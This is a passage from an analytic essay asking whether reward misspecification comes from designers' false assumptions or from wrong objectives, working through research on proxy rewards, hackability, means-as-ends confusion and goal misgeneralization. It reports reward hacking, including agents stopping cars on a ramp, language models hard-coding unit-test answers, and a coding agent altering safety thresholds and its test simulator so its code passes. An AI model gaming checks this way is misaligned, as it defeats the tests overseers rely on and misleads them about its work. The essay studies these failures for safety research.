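The only rewards that work in reality have r₂ greater than r₁, and the person would reject all of them as mistaken. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that there is no single "true" reward to recover, and that this rules out methods like inverse reward design, which look for one reward that suits both environments. The expectations, however, carry over unchanged from one domain to the other.

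That conclusion is too strong, because the example depends on attaching rewards only to switches. If the person could instead give the robot a reward of 1 for being in the safe state and 0 for being in the unsafe state, she would expect it to press switch 1, but it would press switch 2 and end up where she wanted. The reward is human-sufficient and is not misspecified, even though her belief about the switches is still false.

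The same approach works whenever there are finitely many states, the person wants the robot to reach one goal and avoid certain states, and each domain has a policy that does this. She can assign a reward of 1 to the goal, a large penalty to the forbidden states, and 0 to all other states. If the penalty is large enough, any policy that enters a forbidden state is worse than one that earns nothing, and among the remaining policies only those that reach the goal earn a positive reward. Every optimal policy therefore meets her expectations in both domains.

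This does not refute the theorem, which is only that some example exists. But the two-switch example mainly illustrates what can go wrong when a designer rewards the means she expects the robot to use, a mistake that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. If she rewards the outcome instead, the design may not depend on her being right about the means.

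### Asking about states

Mechergui and Sreedharan also developed an algorithm for the case where the person wants the robot to reach some states and avoid others, and P^H returns the optimal policies. Given D^H, D^R and the written reward, it works as follows:

1. List every state that no optimal policy visits in D^H. All the forbidden states must be on this list, because a reward that led the robot into one would not have been human-sufficient.
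2. List every state that all optimal policies visit in D^H. All the goal states must be on this list, for a similar reason.
3. Look for a policy in D^R that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second.
4. If there is none, ask the person about a state that stands in the way ("do I need to avoid this?"), update the lists and try again.

Each step reduces to linear programs, a standard kind of optimization problem. In the worst case the algorithm asks about every state.

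They tested it in five gridworld domains, with random layouts at four grid sizes, and made each D^H by slightly altering the real task. In the walkway domain, for instance, the human model lacks a movable walkway that the robot can use. A program answered the questions from the true expectation sets. The comparison method was a modified form of inverse reward design that could not ask questions. On the largest grids, the averages and standard deviations were:

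| Domain | Grid | Questions asked by the algorithm | Expectations violated by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 ± 2.91 | 3.6 ± 3.9 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 ± 2.87 | 6 ± 3.7 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.44 ± 2.07 | 1 ± 0.57 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.44 ± 1.85 | 1.3 ± 0.6 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 ± 6.27 | 1.42 ± 0.51 |

The algorithm's queries covered only a small fraction of the states, and even on the largest grids it took under four minutes on average. An earlier querying method solved none of the problems within half an hour. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm is guaranteed never to violate an expectation, provided that D^H correctly describes the person's beliefs and the person answers truthfully.

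The comparison with inverse reward design is weak evidence against the original method. The modified version calculates no posterior. It gives a high reward to everything on the second list and a negative one to everything on the first, then maximizes the total. The original method avoided lava by considering many possible rewards and planning for the worst of them, which this version does not do. The algorithm could also request correct answers, which the baseline could not. The experiment therefore shows that a few well-chosen questions can resolve conflicts between two known models, at least in small gridworlds, but it does not test whether real designers fail because their models are wrong.

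### What the definition decides in advance

Expectation Alignment seems to support the strong thesis that every misspecified reward results from a false assumption. Suppose that D^H is the same as D^R, P^H includes every optimal policy, and the reward is human-sufficient. Then the person anticipated every policy that is optimal in reality, and each of these policies meets all her expectations, so the reward cannot be misspecified. So whenever a reward is misspecified in the sense of Definition 5, either the person was wrong about the task or she failed to anticipate an optimal policy.

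This result follows from the definitions alone, so it is not evidence about how real designers go wrong. Definition 5 counts a reward as misspecified only if it is human-sufficient, meaning that it would have worked if the person's beliefs had been true. Suppose the designers of the block-stacking robot had an accurate model in which flipping the block earned the full reward, and P^H returned every optimal policy. Most people would call their reward misspecified, but Definition 5 would exclude it because it fails even in the designers' own model.

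Other mistakes fall outside the definition too. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people reason badly about probabilities and may misjudge whether a policy meets their expectations. But whether a reward is human-sufficient depends on what the policy would actually do in the designer's model, D^H, so a designer who miscalculates within that model has not written a human-sufficient reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan also set aside bugs in the reward code. If nobody had formed an expectation about some harm, causing it violates nothing in E^H.

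Other formal work starts with the kind of error that this definition leaves out. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) represents the designer's preferences between outcomes as a function r*. The designer gives the agent a proxy r̂ that only approximates r*, because the preferences are too complex to state exactly. The set-up does not include a designer's model of the world, so the proxy can misrepresent the designer's preferences between outcomes even if the designer knows everything about the environment. Neither set of definitions can show which kind of error is more common, because each assumes one kind.

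Even under Definition 5, designers can misspecify a reward without holding a false belief about the environment. The planning function P^H is a belief about the optimizer, so it is part of L. If the designers of the boat-racing agent were wrong only in expecting it to race as people do, D^H would equal D^R, and the only error would be in P^H.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study people's beliefs about how well a trained system will perform in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a system on people's choices between examples of behaviour. In one of their examples, a person compares a short route along a cliff edge with a longer route inland. The short route is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will drive imperfectly, preferring that route could send it over the edge. A person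 who understands the road and the cliff can still make this mistake by overestimating how well the car will drive.

In their model, the person judges an action by how well things would go if the agent then behaved as she expects. In their human study, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In separate simulations, results were often worse when the person giving feedback assumed that the agent would act optimally. P^H can therefore do damage on its own, and a formalism that merged it with D^H would hide the difference between them.

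### Where the designer's model would come from

The algorithm takes D^H as known, but designers are often unaware of their own assumptions. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up co-written by Sreedharan, replaces the single model with a set of candidates. In the paper's example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum. She does not know that the city has a metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, and she may want to see both. She does not mention them because she thinks every route includes them.

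Tulli and her colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path to the goal goes through it. Their algorithm finds the bottlenecks in each candidate human model, treats them as unstated things the person might want, and asks about them only when the robot cannot include them all in its plan. On 8 × 8 grids in three of four domains, it needed about 3 questions on average, compared with about 12 for a method that asked about everything. These experiments were also simulations, and the researchers left user studies for later.

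The method still needs a source of candidate transition functions. Tulli and her colleagues point out that the set could always include every possible one, but almost any state is a bottleneck under some transition function, so a set that large would not help identify which states the person had in mind. Their experiments used at most 20 candidates, and the method can miss an unstated goal if none of the candidates resembles what the person believes.

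*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) provides direct evidence that people's false beliefs about an environment affect the feedback they give a learning system. In a randomized trial with 211 participants, the researchers first gave people an understanding of how movement worked in a gridworld, then changed that understanding with written instructions. The participants' beliefs partly explained their feedback, whether they chose between two trajectories, corrected one or decided when to switch the robot off. A standard reward-learning method would treat the effects of these beliefs as evidence of preferences.

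The trial supports the mechanism behind Expectation Alignment for feedback, but not for written reward functions. Because the researchers deliberately influenced participants' beliefs, the trial also cannot show how often designers have false beliefs in ordinary work or how many real failures those beliefs cause.

D^H and D^R share the same states, so the framework is less suited to someone who is mistaken about which state she is looking at. The person who saw the robot hand in front of the camera may have understood how hands and objects move and still made this mistake. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents such mistakes with a function that maps each observation to probabilities for the trajectories that might have produced it. For the misleading video, the function would give a high probability to trajectories in which the hand holds the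 object.

D^R can also be wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan treat it as the real task, but in practice a robot has only an estimate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner with an inaccurate model of how its environment changes, and derives how errors in its beliefs about the current state carry over into the reward it learns. This error adds to the usual error from limited data. So a false model in the machine can make the learned objective wrong even if the person giving feedback has made no mistake.

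One way to avoid needing D^H is to ask people which outcomes they prefer without asking how those outcomes would come about. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) does this with imagined trajectories. For a pandemic lockdown policy, a person might choose between few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown and more cases with looser rules. Some of the imagined combinations may be physically impossible, but a preference between them can still reveal what someone wants. In three simulated domains, the resulting rewards matched the intended ones better than rewards that a language model wrote directly. But the preferences came from a known reward function or a language model, so the experiments do not show whether people can set aside their beliefs about what is likely when they answer. A language model also chose the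 features to compare and guessed their ranges. If it leaves out a feature that matters, as Alice left out lava, none of the comparisons will include that feature.

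## The case that the objective itself is wrong

A designer can be right about everything in the environment and still specify the wrong reward. In terms of the relation W, L, Opt(r) ⊢ R, the environment assumptions W are true, training works as well as expected, and the policy earns as much of the reward r as any policy could, but the requirement R still fails because it doesn't follow from these premises. The remedy is a different r. If some failures are like this, false assumptions cannot explain all reward misspecification.

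### The flipped block

The robot that flipped a red Lego block instead of stacking it on a blue one is a good candidate for a wrong objective. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot was not touching the block. If both blocks have height h, that face is h above the table when the red block is stacked correctly, and also when it lies upside down on the table. The reward is therefore the same, and flipping a block is easier than picking it up and placing it.

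Krakovna and colleagues treat this as an incomplete description of the outcome. They would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the blue block's top face. Both criteria describe what a stack is and give the designers no information about how blocks behave.

Someone who favours the false-assumption view could still propose a missing statement:

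W: The red block's bottom face is at height h only when the block is on top of the blue one.

This statement is indicative and false, and someone could check it without knowing what the designers wanted. It resembles the false assumption in the classroom version of the Warsaw landing. But an engineer could think hard about runways and still overlook aquaplaning, whereas anyone who has held a Lego block knows that W is false. The designers needed to compare their reward with their own idea of a stack, not to learn more about the world, so the omitted criteria explain the failure better than W does.

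### Nine wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic study of what happens when agents train on a reward that is known to be wrong. They distinguish three kinds of error:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong.
- *Ontological error*: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time.
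- *Scope error*: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, such as traffic on highways only.

They built nine such proxies in four simulated environments. In one, the agent controlled some of the cars on a road network. In the others, it set COVID restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, flew a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*, or gave insulin to a patient with Type 1 diabetes. For each proxy they also wrote a "true" reward, which they used only to evaluate the trained agents. They then trained neural networks of different sizes. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

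| Environment | Error | Proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? | Was there a sharp change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
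| COVID | Misweighting | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Ontological | Penalty for shooting included | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward in more capable agents. In four of these cases the drop was sudden, and the agents' behaviour changed qualitatively as the networks grew. The clearest example is a car joining a highway from a ramp, with the average speed of all the cars as the proxy. Agents with small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars only slightly. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This keeps the people in that car from reaching their destination, but it can raise the average speed.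 Suppose there are nine cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If merging slows all ten to 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If the tenth car stays still and the others travel at 30, the average is 27.

The table covers only changes in network size, so its one bad result out of four may understate the harm of misweighting. When Pan and colleagues instead trained a *Riverraid* agent for longer on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell. *Riverraid* therefore counts as a bad result when the agent is trained for longer, but not when its network is made larger. The counts also don't show which errors designers usually make, because the researchers chose the nine proxies themselves.

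Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, the two were positively correlated, even in the agents that scored highest on the proxy, and reward hacking happened anyway. A designer who checks for this correlation can therefore be right about the environment and still have no guarantee of R.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in newer systems. Optimizing a proxy harder may improve the true reward up to a "hacking threshold" and reduce it after that. The paper proves that there is at most one such turning point under quite general conditions.

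### Which of these errors come from false assumptions?

Scope errors fit the false-assumption view best. A city that measures speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. The city has implicitly assumed that highway traffic does not affect traffic elsewhere, which is an ordinary claim about roads. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which still uses Pan and colleagues' three categories, mentions language models that pass unit tests by hard-coding the answers instead of writing general code. One could also call this a scope error, because the tests cover only some inputs and their designers assumed that a program that passed them would work on the rest.

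Ontological errors are mixed. Using speed in place of commute time works only if raising the average speed shortens the average commute, which is false when a car can wait on the ramp forever. In an even simpler example, some agents playing *Riverraid* found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they earned a high reward for surviving without shooting. The design depended on time passing only while the plane was flying.

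In the glucose case, the proxy was a medical measure of the risk of dangerous glucose levels, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient without much money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. At these prices, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. A designer who knew every fact about diabetes and prices would still have to decide whether to minimize risk or cost. Many people would choose to minimize risk, which would make the proxy the better objective and the "true" reward the mistake.

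The COVID case could reflect either a false assumption about the world or a wrong objective. The proxy included infections and the severity of restrictions but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the public would have faced strict rules while there were few visible signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues think could cause unrest. The imagined designer may have thought that people would accept early restrictions, or she may have forgotten to include public acceptance among the things she wanted. Pan and colleagues call this error ontological, but it could also count as extreme misweighting, because leaving a consideration out is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

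Misweighting is the hardest kind of error for the false-assumption view to explain. Suppose a traffic planner wants to reduce both commute time and acceleration, and regards one unit of acceleration as being as bad as one minute of travel. She mistakenly writes a reward in which it is only half as bad. There are two possible plans:

- Plan A takes 20 minutes and involves 10 units of acceleration.
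- Plan B takes 24 minutes and involves 4 units.

By her real standards, A has a total penalty of 20 + 10 = 30 and B has 24 + 4 = 28, so B is better. By the reward she wrote, the penalties are 20 + 5 = 25 for A and 24 + 2 = 26 for B, so the agent chooses A. The only error is in the weight, and she may know the exact figures for both plans.

One could reply that she assumed the quickest plan would also have the least acceleration. If that were true, both weights would lead to the same choice, and perhaps something similar was true in the three cases where misweighting did no harm in larger networks. But the design depends on this assumption only because the weight is wrong. With the right weight, the agent would choose correctly whether or not the assumption was true. The false assumption therefore explains why the wrong weight did harm, but not why the reward was wrong.

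However, a weight can contain a factual claim. Pan and colleagues' example penalizes acceleration to reduce carbon emissions. The weight on acceleration is the product of two numbers: how much carbon a unit of acceleration emits, and how much the planner minds each gram of carbon. The first number is indicative and the second is optative. If the planner halved the weight by mistake, she may have underestimated emissions, which is a false assumption about the environment, or misjudged how much she cares about carbon, which is not. Nobody can tell which mistake she made from the weight alone.

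Rewards for large models combine many more considerations than this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists "compressed objectives", unconstrained optimization and static evaluation among the causes of reward hacking. One remedy it reviews is to replace a single sparse number with more detailed signals. This would make misweighting easier to notice, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the signals against each other.

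### When a proxy can never mislead

How different can a proxy be from the true reward before optimizing it becomes dangerous? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a precise answer. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

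J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the total reward under one and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, they are *unhackable*. Both totals use the same transition probabilities, so two reward functions can be hackable even if nobody has a false belief about the environment.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. A proxy of [1, 0, 0] is hackable because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two clean. By contrast, [1, 1, 0] is safe if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. To raise this proxy, the robot must clean at least one more room out of the attic and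 bedroom, and the only room it can neglect in exchange is the kitchen, so the true reward never falls.

Getting the values slightly wrong can also be safe. If the true values are [1, 1.5, 2], the robot can treat all three rooms as equal without preferring a worse plan to a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, this proxy is no longer safe. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 under the proxy and cleaning the kitchen alone earns 1, but the true values are 2.5 and 3.

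The safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. Take the proxy [1, 1, 0] again, and compare two policies:

- Clean the attic with probability 0.6 and nothing else. The proxy total is 0.6 and the true total is 0.6.
- Clean the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.5. The proxy total is 0.5 and the true total is 1.5.

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, even though the second is much better for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them gives every policy the same total reward.

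The proof relies on a policy's expected total reward being linear in its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state (with later visits counting for less). If we picture the visit counts as a position on a map, each reward function has one uphill direction. When two reward functions have different uphill directions, some step goes up for one and down for the other. Stochastic policies allow arbitrarily small steps in every direction, so there is always a pair of policies that the two reward functions rank in opposite order. Such a pair exists even among policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy.

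Useful unhackable proxies do exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line.

Unhackability is a very strict standard, because a single bad pair of policies violates it even if training would never reach either one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Under this definition, such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy, so an imperfect proxy can still be unhackable. The theorem therefore shows that almost any simplification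 of an objective can conflict with the original, but not that the conflict will cause a failure.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also compares wrong rewards with wrong beliefs about the environment. It calls two transition models exploitable if one policy is better than another under the first model and worse under the second. Whenever a false model reverses the order of two policies, some false reward also reverses them in the true environment. But an objective can be wrong in ways that no false model could reproduce. Suppose the true reward is 1 whenever a robot presses button A, and the proxy reward is 1 whenever it presses button B. "Always press A" earns more true reward than "always press B" no matter what the buttons do to the world, so no false belief about their effects could reverse the order.

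The proof of the positive half of this result constructs a false reward that reverses the ranking of one chosen pair of policies. That reward need not match the false model's ranking of any other policies, so the result does not show that false assumptions amount to wrong objectives.

### Objectives too complex to write down

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* considers an agent that knows the true environment and maximizes a proxy r̂ in it, so a misunderstanding of the world cannot explain a bad outcome. The paper compares two extreme cases. A robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. A very capable agent that maximizes a reward unrelated to what its designer wants might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. The paper calls an outcome catastrophic if the expected true reward falls below a threshold V†,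 set somewhere between the expected true rewards in these two cases.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information r̂ must contain about the true reward r* to avoid catastrophe:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ v)

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the two rewards, measured in bits. The number v is close to the true reward we would expect from an agent that maximizes an unrelated reward. To define p, take the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face; p is the highest such chance for any outcome. D measures how far apart two probabilities are:

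D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

If V† is 0.5 and v is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, r̂ must contain at least 4 million bits about r*, or half a megabyte. Many photographs are larger than that, so the conclusion that a safe objective needs a prohibitive amount of information depends on much more extreme numbers. The paper argues for such numbers using the example of a coding agent, where an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one safe outcome might therefore take terabytes, and the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them.

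She would need so many because she fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the agent can reach. If her first choice is unreachable, the proxy must also identify a safe second choice, and so on. The factor 1/p is roughly the length of this list of choices. If she knew in advance which outcomes were reachable, p could be close to 1 and the bound in the example would fall to about 4 bits. So the designer in the theorem holds no false assumption, but she doesn't know all the relevant facts. The theorem supports the view that objectives are hard to state, but it is not a clear case of a designer who fully knows the environment and still gets the objective wrong.

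The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible gives the agent no information about a nearly identical one. In a second version, the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes. The paper argues that the bound could still be enormous, because if one outcome in a group is unreachable, the others probably are too.

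The paper's most concrete example fits the false-assumption view fairly well. An electricity company rewards a coding agent for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The company had assumed that the thresholds and the simulator would stay as they were. The paper argues that designers can fix any one failure after noticing it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can write a complete objective, but it applies equally to a complete list of assumptions.

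### Means treated as ends

Marklund and colleagues describe a more surprising way to get an objective wrong, in which the designer builds correct beliefs about the environment into the reward. People want terminal goals for their own sake and instrumental goals only because they lead to something else. An agent rewarded for an instrumental goal may keep pursuing it and never move on to the terminal goal.

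Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. If the agent chooses "move", it goes to the instrumental goal with probability ε and otherwise remains where it is.
- At the *instrumental goal*, the reward is −1. "Move" takes the agent to the terminal goal, and "stay" keeps it where it is.
- At the *terminal goal*, the reward is M. The agent then returns to the common state.

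Let M = 20 and ε = 1/100. The best policy is to always move. On average, the agent spends 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

Now suppose the designer writes a proxy that is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it gives a reward of M/20 = 1 instead of −1. Under this proxy, an agent that always moves gets 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal gets 1 a step. The policy that maximizes the proxy therefore goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, where the true reward is −1 a step, the worst any policy can do.

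The designer had good reason to consider the instrumental goal valuable, since it is one step away from a reward of 20. Marklund and colleagues measure this with the *value* of a state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards under the best policy, compared with the average. With the common state's value set to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal goal about 19.8. The designer's reward of 1 for the instrumental goal is only a small part of its value. But value measures how useful it is to reach a state, whereas the agent collects the reward again on every step it spends there.

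They define the degree of this mistake as a number β between 0 and 1, where, apart from changes of scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here V is the value. The proxy in the example has a β of about 0.10, and with these values of M and ε, a β slightly above 0.06 would be enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal. Their Theorem 1 shows that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to the worst possible result if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

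A false assumption about the environment could help explain this failure, but only because the reward is wrong, as with the traffic planner's weight. With M = 20, the proxy misleads the agent only if ε is below 1/19. If ε were 1/15, a full cycle would take 17 steps on average and earn 21, which is more than 1 a step, so the agent would keep moving as intended. One could therefore say that the designer relied on the agent leaving the common state within 19 steps on average. But under the true reward, always moving is the best policy for any ε above 0, so the designer would not need that assumption.

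Putting beliefs about means into a reward is not always harmful. Knox and colleagues, cited by Marklund and colleagues, noted that the best policy stays the same if the reward for an action is its *advantage*, which is how much worse it is than the best available action. But agents did poorly in a set of simulated tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

### Learning a reward from choices

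The same confusion can arise when a system infers the reward from a person's choices between short clips, as with the robot hand. The usual method assumes that the probability of choosing a clip depends on the total reward in each clip. But people also care about where a clip ends. Someone watching a robot climb towards a key may prefer the clip in which it gets closer, even though neither clip shows it reaching the key.

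Theorem 2 in Marklund and colleagues' paper shows that if people choose in this way, the method can learn value instead of reward. Suppose every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, one ending in state s and the other in s′. The starting state provides the same reward in both clips, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value, V(s) − V(s′). The learning method explains the same choice by the difference in reward, r̂(s) − r̂(s′). With unlimited data, the best fit makes these differences equal, so if the comparisons connect all the states, the learned reward r̂ is the value V plus a constant.

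In the three-state example, the system would learn rewards of about 0, 18.6 and 19.8. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns 18.6 a step, while always moving earns about 0.38. With ε = 1/100, the resulting policy is the worst possible one whenever M is greater than about 1.01, which covers nearly every case in which the terminal goal is worth its penalty of 1. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

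Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a learned reward, and it climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. According to Marklund and colleagues, it stayed because it could collect reward indefinitely on the top rung, whereas completing the level would end the game. They also imagine an AI therapist that learns to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder from human therapists' transcripts. Asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a useful early step. A system rewarded for such steps might repeat them forever, because a cured patient would provide no more reward.

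Theorem 2 is weaker evidence for the wrong-objective view than the hand-written proxy, because it involves a false indicative statement. The person's beliefs about the environment are correct, but the learning method relies on the false assumption that people choose clips only for the reward within them. This is best counted as a learner assumption, since it concerns what training on people's choices will produce. One could also put it in W, because the people giving feedback are part of the machine's environment. Either way, researchers could test it by studying how people choose, and correcting it would change the reward the system learns.

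### Did the designer predict the wrong policy?

An obvious reply to all of these examples is that the designer must have expected the robot to stack the block, or the agent to pass through the instrumental goal, and she was wrong. In terms of Expectation Alignment, her false belief is in P^H.

The reply is correct about the belief, but it does not show that the failure came from a false assumption about the environment. In the three-state example, anyone who knows ε and the proxy can work out that staying earns 1 per step and always moving earns 0.21. The designer already had every fact she needed, and either made a mistake in her reasoning or never did the calculation. Writing down "the agent will move on from the instrumental goal" might have prompted her to check. But once she found that it was false, she would have had to change the reward, because her description of the environment was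 already correct.

The reply is more convincing when the prediction depends on how capable the agent is. A team that had trained only small networks on the traffic task would have seen the car merge every time, and might have concluded that training would never produce anything worse. That conclusion is an empirical claim about the learner, and nobody could have worked out from the reward alone how large a network had to be before it failed. This false assumption about the learner helps explain why a sensible team might have used the reward. But stopping the car would have earned a higher average speed all along, and the small networks had not learned to do it.

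Pan and colleagues knew that all nine of their proxy rewards were wrong, because they had designed them that way. Five of the proxies still led more capable agents to do worse on the true reward. A bad reward can therefore cause the failure even when nobody has made a mistaken prediction, though such a mistake can explain why someone chooses a bad reward.

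## Distribution shift and the goals a system learns

A system can fail in new situations even if its reward is correct. In the best-known experiments on such failures in reinforcement learning, researchers attribute them to what the system learned, although distribution shift looks like the clearest case of a false assumption about the environment. Anyone who trains a system in one set of situations and uses it in another relies on the two being alike.

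### What training assumes about use

Suppose a system has to predict a label y from an input x, such as "cat" or "dog" from a picture. Developers train it on examples from a distribution P_train(x, y), hold some examples back, and measure how often it labels those correctly. To conclude that it will be correct equally often in use, they rely on an environment assumption:

W: P_use(x, y) = P_train(x, y)

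The probability of an input and a label occurring together is P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how often the input occurs and P(y | x) is how likely the label is given that input. Either can change. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a classifier that learns from photos of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons. P(x) changes, but a picture of a cat still counts as a cat, so P(y | x) stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. A change in P(y | x) is called concept shift.

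For a numerical example, imagine a cleaning robot that sees each patch of floor as dark or light and has to predict whether it is dirty. In the training flats, 20 percent of patches are dark. Of the dark patches, 90 percent are dirty, compared with 2 percent of the light ones. The best rule is to clean the dark patches and leave the light ones, which is wrong for 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 3.6 percent of patches. The robot then uses this rule in two houses:

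| Place | Patches that are dark | Dark patches that are dirty | Light patches that are dirty | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training flats | 20% | 90% | 2% | 3.6% |
| House with muddy dogs | 70% | 90% | 2% | 7.6% |
| House with some dark tiles | 20% | 25% | 2% | 16.6% |

In the house with dogs, only P(x) has changed. The robot makes more mistakes, but no other rule based on colour would do better. In the house with dark tiles, P(y | x) has changed, and the robot would make fewer mistakes (6.6 percent) if it cleaned nothing. More data from the training flats would not reveal this change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no learner can be robust to arbitrary changes in P(y | x), so a system needs new information, such as new labelled examples, to adapt to them.

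A third house might have blue carpets, which were not in the robot's training data. Those data then provide no value of P(y | x) for blue carpets to compare with the value in the new house. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the inputs in training and in use do not cover the same range.

In reinforcement learning, P(x) corresponds to how often an agent encounters each situation, and P(y | x) to what its actions lead to there and how much reward they earn.

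### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game unrelated to the boat race CoastRunners. The agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. The game generates a new layout for each level, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

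When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles. They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further. Even without any such levels in training, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some influence on its behaviour.

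It is harder to establish what the agent had learned instead. It might have been heading right or heading for the end wall. When the wall was made permeable, the agent passed through it in all 114 cases where it reached it. But the agent also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and guides training. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so "the goal it learned" is a summary of behaviour and may not correspond to any single thing inside the network.

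Whether moving the coin changes P(x) or P(y | x) depends on how we describe the input. If x is the whole screen, only P(x) changes. The agent sees screens that never occurred in training, but touching the coin still earns 10 points wherever it is. If x is only the agent's position, P(y | x) changes, because the agent always received the reward at the end of the level in training and often does not in the new levels. An agent that has learned to follow position therefore faces concept shift even though the rules of the game are the same.

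In another experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze whose cheese was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep pursuing a substitute for the intended goal even when the substitute works badly in some training levels.

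### A correct reward and an unintended goal

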